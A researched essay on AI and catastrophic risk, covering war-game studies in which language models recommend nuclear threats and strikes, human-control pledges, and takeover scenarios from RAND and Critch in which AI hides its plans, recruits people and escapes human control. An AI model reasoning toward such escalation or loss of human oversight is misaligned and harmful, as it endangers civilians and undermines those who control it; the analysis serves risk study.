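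The rules probably contributed to this. A side could win by using nuclear weapons, and every game ended with a winner. Payne told the models playing one of the leaders that the character was unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Language models are good at playing assigned roles, so some of this aggression may be acting. Payne also notes that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios.

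### How much the rules matter

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with far more repetitions. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military AI for the US government. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. In about half, the model had to advise a nuclear state in a crisis. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

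In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. They recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias.

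The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, its recommendation was nuclear in some runs and non-nuclear in others. An official who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce different advice.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the prompt could change whether a model recommended a nuclear strike. Nine models advised an imaginary country on a single move in a game against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. A nuclear strike won the game immediately, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models recommended one in most runs whatever the language.

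In another version, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude which language to reason in. Claude recommended a strike in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese, it often mentioned the moral gravity of killing millions of people. Touchent suggests this may reflect how Japanese writing deals with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but can't confirm this without access to the training data.

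All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results give a good idea of how much the rules matter.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen: advice in realistic crises | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: one move, certain victory, no retaliation (in English) | 100% of runs |

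These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. But they vary so widely that no single figure can describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

### What the games can show about governments

None of the three 2026 studies compared the models with people playing the same game. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did, using a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. Rivera and colleagues also say their models were less cautious than people tend to be in similar war games. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that US officials and experts who played Cold War games were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

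People can also be aggressive in hypothetical scenarios. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 US soldiers. Respondents didn't have to live with the consequences of their answers, which is a reason to doubt that any hypothetical choice, by a person or a model, is a good guide to a real crisis.

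The games are useful for finding faults in models before governments rely on them, such as never suggesting a concession or giving different advice when asked again. They are much less useful for predicting wars, because a government would probably give a model secret intelligence and its own instructions, and officials would question the advice. Developers have also released newer models since these tests.

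The biggest gap is that these studies don't measure whether a model's advice changes a human leader's decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying this next. Researchers could give officials the same crisis scenario with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions. This would be more informative than another contest between models.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are North Korea and Israel, and Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. No state is known to have let AI decide whether to launch. Maas and colleagues report that some US commentators have called for an automatic retaliation system, but that senior defence officials insist on keeping a human involved.

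In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the statement. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, but what they agreed is less clear. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this.

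Other accounts were vaguer. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what they would be, and that China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 statement because it applies to all military decisions. But without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the two governments understood it the same way.

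A written promise would still leave open what counts as human control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to launch its missiles if a nuclear attack cut off contact with the Kremlin. It was largely automatic but kept a small number of human operators. It might therefore have met a promise that humans would always be involved, even though the operators would have had little time or information to question its output.

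Promises of human control are also hard to check, because no country will let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command system. And they deal mainly with the first of the six pathways, because a president who launches after a false warning or a model's bad advice has still made the decision personally. The promises are worth having because they rule out the most reckless option, but they do little about the more likely ways AI could contribute to a war.

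### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

RAND's 2025 study of AI and extinction asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no scenario could be described in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate to kill everyone. Vermeer describes this as an analysis of what would be physically possible, although The Sociable calls the scenarios war games.

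In the nuclear scenario, AI somehow gains the ability to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that this would probably not cause extinction. People live in too many places for the explosions to kill them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation. Even if AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less smoke than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The team considered diseases and extremely powerful greenhouse gases more plausible routes to extinction.

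The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the real danger is losing control, because once AI was in charge, it would have as long as it liked to kill the survivors. This is a reasonable objection to a study that looks at one attack at a time, but a nuclear war might also destroy the power stations and factories that AI depends on. Vermeer's team lists the ability to keep going without humans as one of four things AI would need to cause human extinction. The others are having that goal, controlling the necessary weapons or factories, and being able to get people to help while hiding its plans.

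AI could contribute to an ordinary nuclear war without any of the four. Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a nuclear war could start by accident if a false warning convinced a leader that an attack had begun.

Extinction is also an extremely high threshold. By RAND's standard, a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would not count as extinction, because more than 800,000 would survive. A war that starved a tenth of humanity would fall far short of extinction, yet it would be worse than any disaster in history. RAND's finding is therefore reassuring about human survival, but it provides almost no evidence on whether military AI could help cause severe global harm.

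### Why a small change in risk matters

Nuclear war would be so destructive that a small change in its probability greatly changes the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. The figures in this table are invented and assume a war that kills a billion people, a death toll within the wide range of the famine estimates.

| Invented example | Chance of war each year | Chance within 50 years | Expected deaths per year |
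|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5% | 22% | 5 million |
| AI makes war more likely | 0.6% | 26% | 6 million |
| AI makes war less likely | 0.4% | 18% | 4 million |

Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes, so in most years the actual number would be zero. Raising or lowering the annual risk of nuclear war by a tenth of a percentage point adds or removes a million expected deaths a year. If better warning systems reduced the risk by more than automated advice raised it, military AI would make the world safer overall.

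Nobody has measured the real yearly chances of nuclear war, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The Soviet Union became the second country with nuclear weapons in 1949, and in the 77 years since then no country has used one in war. Statistically, that record is compatible with any constant yearly chance from almost zero to about 4%. The chance hasn't been constant, since it must have been higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in a quiet year. Even if it were constant, telling a 0.5% chance from a 0.6% chance would take tens of thousands of years of records.

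Researchers try to estimate the risk of nuclear war by counting false alarms and other close calls, then asking experts how likely each was to end in war. Maas and colleagues describe the results as imperfect and extremely uncertain. The experts have little evidence to base their estimates on, because every close call so far has ended without a war.

Individual steps towards nuclear war would be easier to measure than the overall risk. Governments could record how often warning software raises false alarms in tests and how often officers notice its mistakes. They could also test whether leaders in exercises choose differently when a model advises them. The results could show whether a particular system was making one of those steps more likely, though they wouldn't give the probability of nuclear war.

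## Whether machines could change the atmosphere itself

Scientists have worked out only one way a war could change the climate of the whole planet, which is through soot from burning cities. Some writers on AI suggest that machines could alter the air more directly, by heating it with greenhouse gases or by using up its oxygen. Both ideas are conjecture because nobody has tried either, but anyone can estimate how much material they would take.

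### RAND's greenhouse gas scenario

In a 2025 study of AI and extinction, RAND researchers were more worried about greenhouse gases than about nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American that speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He says a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

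Vermeer points out that 300 million tonnes is less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, but this comparison understates the difficulty. The world emits only about 9,000 tonnes a year of the most potent of these gases. Such gases are mostly fluorine by weight, so making 300 million tonnes would take roughly 50 years of the world's current output of fluorspar, the main ore of fluorine.

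It is also unclear whether 300 million tonnes would be enough. Over a century, the most potent gases warm the climate more than 20,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide, so 300 million tonnes would equal about 6 trillion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or 110 years of world emissions at the 2025 rate. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Ukraine's emissions, this would add about 2.7°C, though the eventual warming might be nearer 5°C because these gases last so long. That would be a disaster, but it is within the range of ordinary climate change that Vermeer thinks people would survive. His conclusion seems to require the upper end of "a few hundred million" tonnes, or a climate that responds unusually strongly.

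An operation on this scale would be hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than expected. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret stockpile of 300 million tonnes that leaked a thousandth of its contents would release more than 20 times that yearly excess. But the scientists took about five years to notice the excess, and their instruments can detect gas only after it has escaped.

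*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that the study called the scenario "a true extinction threat" that might disprove its starting hypothesis. The study also said that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect." People who controlled enough chemical factories and wanted to cause extinction wouldn't need AI. Vermeer recommends restricting the chemicals, which would help whether people or AI were responsible.

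The gases would make a poor weapon in a war, because they would spread around the world within a year or two and heat the attacker's country as well. A 1977 treaty also bans hostile changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The treaty has 78 member states, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

### Critch's automated economy

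Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of AI disasters described at the start, makes a different argument, in which nobody sets out to harm the atmosphere. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" of companies run by software with less and less human involvement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells this scenario using a steel company. The company's software starts buying from automated suppliers because they reply in seconds, while human ones take hours. Eventually the automated companies can supply each other with everything they need. They keep expanding production and use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

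*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sets out the argument in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it.
2. Competition pushes institutions to hand control to AI, because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with each other.
3. People can't agree on when or how much to slow this down.
4. Once the companies depend only on each other, they have no commercial reason to protect people, and eventually harm them.

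All four steps concern an economy outside human control, and they could happen in peacetime. War becomes a risk only when people try to stop the companies. In one version, governments can't shut them down without a civil war. Critch and Russell's best case is a coordinated shutdown followed by decades of economic hardship and possibly famine. Their worst case includes military conflict between humanity and the companies.

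Critch tells separate stories about war, in which weapons rather than changes to the atmosphere kill people. In one, a country's attack-detection system malfunctions and triggers all-out retaliation, and the result is the same whether software or a misinformed human gives the order. In another, both sides in a long war reluctantly build ever more lethal robots until nobody is left.

RAND's scenarios all require someone who wants extinction, but in Critch's story companies cause it as a side effect of production. They differ partly because RAND assumes people could still stop its hypothetical AI, which therefore has to hide, whereas by the end of Critch's story people no longer have that power.

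The fourth step is the weakest. Companies are owned by people, who wouldn't benefit from higher output if it made the air unbreathable. Critch answers objections like this by arguing that boards would supervise their software less and less for fear of losing to faster rivals, even if they all wished everyone would slow down. Much ordinary pollution happens for similar reasons. But governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and running out of oxygen would threaten every owner and official. Critch's argument requires cooperation to fail even under that threat, or to come too late.

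The speed of the collapse also depends on Critch's assumptions. In the fastest version, a factory takes about six hours to build and produces five more each day until its resources run out. If each factory covered a square kilometre and none ran out of resources, then starting from one, they would cover all the land on Earth in about 12 days. Real factories take months or years to build and need mines, power lines and parts from elsewhere. Critch doesn't say how machines would remove those limits.

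*My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out, and a further 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first very capable systems. In the gradual case, people could die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. Based partly on conversations with AI developers, Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to go along willingly with machines replacing humanity. These estimates are one researcher's judgements and are not based on a model of resource use.

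### How much oxygen there is

Oxygen is the easiest item on Critch's list to check. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, put the amount in the air at 37,125 × 10¹⁵ moles. A mole of oxygen weighs 32 grams, so the total mass is:

37,125 × 10¹⁵ × 32 g ≈ 1.19 × 10²¹ g, or about 1,190 trillion tonnes

The amount of oxygen in the atmosphere is falling, mainly because people burn fossil fuels. The Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the atmosphere lost 19 of every million oxygen molecules each year between 1992 and 2009. Burning alone would have caused a slightly bigger loss, but plants took in carbon dioxide and released some oxygen. Keeling and colleagues' figures for 1991 to 2018 give the same rate, or about 23 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, losing a tenth of the oxygen would take more than 5,000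 years.

Fossil fuels would run out long before then. The table compares the oxygen used by several real and hypothetical events.

| Event | Oxygen used (billion tonnes) | Share of the oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of war in Ukraine | 0.3 | 0.00003% |
| City fires in a US-Russia nuclear war | 14 | 0.001% |
| One year of the measured decline | 23 | 0.002% |
| Burning all known fossil fuel reserves | 9,900 | 0.8% |
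| Oxidising all plants, soils and permafrost | 13,900 | 1.2% |
| Burning all fossil fuels, including undiscovered ones | 18,600 | 1.6% |

The first two rows are rough calculations. The Ukraine figure treats all the war's emissions as carbon dioxide from burning oil. The nuclear figure uses the largest fire estimate from the earlier discussion of smoke, about 7 billion tonnes of fuel, and assumes that each tonne burned uses two tonnes of oxygen. Even that war would use less oxygen than the atmosphere now loses in a year. The row for plants and soils sets an upper limit on the oxygen that fires in the countryside could use, including any forest fires started by a war.

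Burning all the fossil fuels, plants and soils would remove about 2.7% of the atmosphere's oxygen. For someone at sea level, that would be like moving about 230 metres higher. Hundreds of thousands of people live in La Paz, Bolivia, at about 3,600 metres, where each breath contains roughly a third less oxygen than at sea level.

The carbon dioxide from burning fuel would be a far bigger problem than the lost oxygen, and would severely damage the climate before the oxygen loss became noticeable. In Keeling and colleagues' high-emissions scenario, oxygen at sea level falls by only 0.8% by 2300, but the world warms by 5.2°C at the peak.

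Machines might try to use oxygen without burning anything, but it is hard to see how they could use enough to change the atmosphere. Rusting iron absorbs oxygen, for example, but most iron ore is already iron oxide, so the metal takes back only about as much oxygen when it rusts as smelting removed from the ore. If the smelter burns coal, the fossil fuel rows already include the oxygen it uses.

War is even further from changing the atmosphere through energy alone. The 4,400 warheads in the largest war in the famine studies would release as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the sun in about 15 seconds. Spread evenly through the atmosphere, that energy would warm the air by less than a thousandth of a degree. To change the climate, a war has to add something to the air that blocks sunlight or traps heat. This takes relatively little material, since 150 million tonnes of soot would be enough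 for a nuclear winter. RAND's scenario would take a similar mass of gas, which would have about 19,000 times the warming effect of all the emissions from four years of war in Ukraine.

### Water and farmland

Critch's argument is stronger for farmland. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Covering it all with today's solar panels would generate about 30 times as much energy as the world now uses. Energy use would take about 115 years to grow that much at 3% a year, but only 19 at 20%. So a machine economy could need that much land within a few decades if it grew far faster than any large economy has. It would probably start with deserts, which are cheap and sunny. The Sahara alone could provide more than 20 times the world's current energy use, though the machines would have to build there and transmit the power.

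Running out of drinking water is less likely, because using water doesn't destroy it and desalination plants can make more from the sea. Desalinating 100 litres a day for each of 8 billion people would take about 3% of the world's electricity. Irrigating crops takes much more water, so farmers would run short first. The danger is that whoever controlled the water or electricity would refuse to share it, which already happens in wars without AI. This could happen quickly in the Gulf, which depends on desalination.

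A large machine economy could also warm the planet with its waste heat. If the world used 100 times as much energy as it does now, all from nuclear reactors, the heat would warm the surface about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less, because the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on it.

Researchers who study AI's current effects on the environment have more modest concerns. *Expert Assessment* (2025) defines AI's systemic environmental risks as large-scale harms to the climate, biodiversity, fresh water and other natural systems. It predicts that these will come more from how AI changes industries and societies than from the resources AI uses directly. For instance, many companies that rely on the same few AI models could make the same damaging decision at once. This could happen while people were still fully in charge, so it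 is easier to study than Critch's scenario, but it would also be much less severe than extinction.

### An AI that is in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, replied to RAND that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people (about 0.01%) and led the country to surrender.

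That figure is too low because it counts only those killed in the bombing. The Netherlands had already fought a much stronger invading army for four days and lost many soldiers, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. But the basic point, that conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they want to rule, is right.

Unlimited time would remove several of the obstacles to RAND's greenhouse gas scenario. An AI that nobody could resist wouldn't need to hide its factories, and it could wait 50 years for the mines. It would still have to keep its own power stations and factories running. More time would help much less with depleting oxygen, because there is only so much material to burn. Changing the atmosphere would also matter less, since an AI with that much power would have quicker ways to kill people.

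The reply doesn't show that AI-driven war could ruin the atmosphere. In its scenario, people lose control before any change to the air. They might lose it through a war, but the Rotterdam example suggests that such a war could end with little environmental damage. The claim then depends on whether an AI could take power and would want people dead. Measurements of soot, emissions and oxygen aren't evidence on that question, and neither is the damage in Ukraine or Iran.
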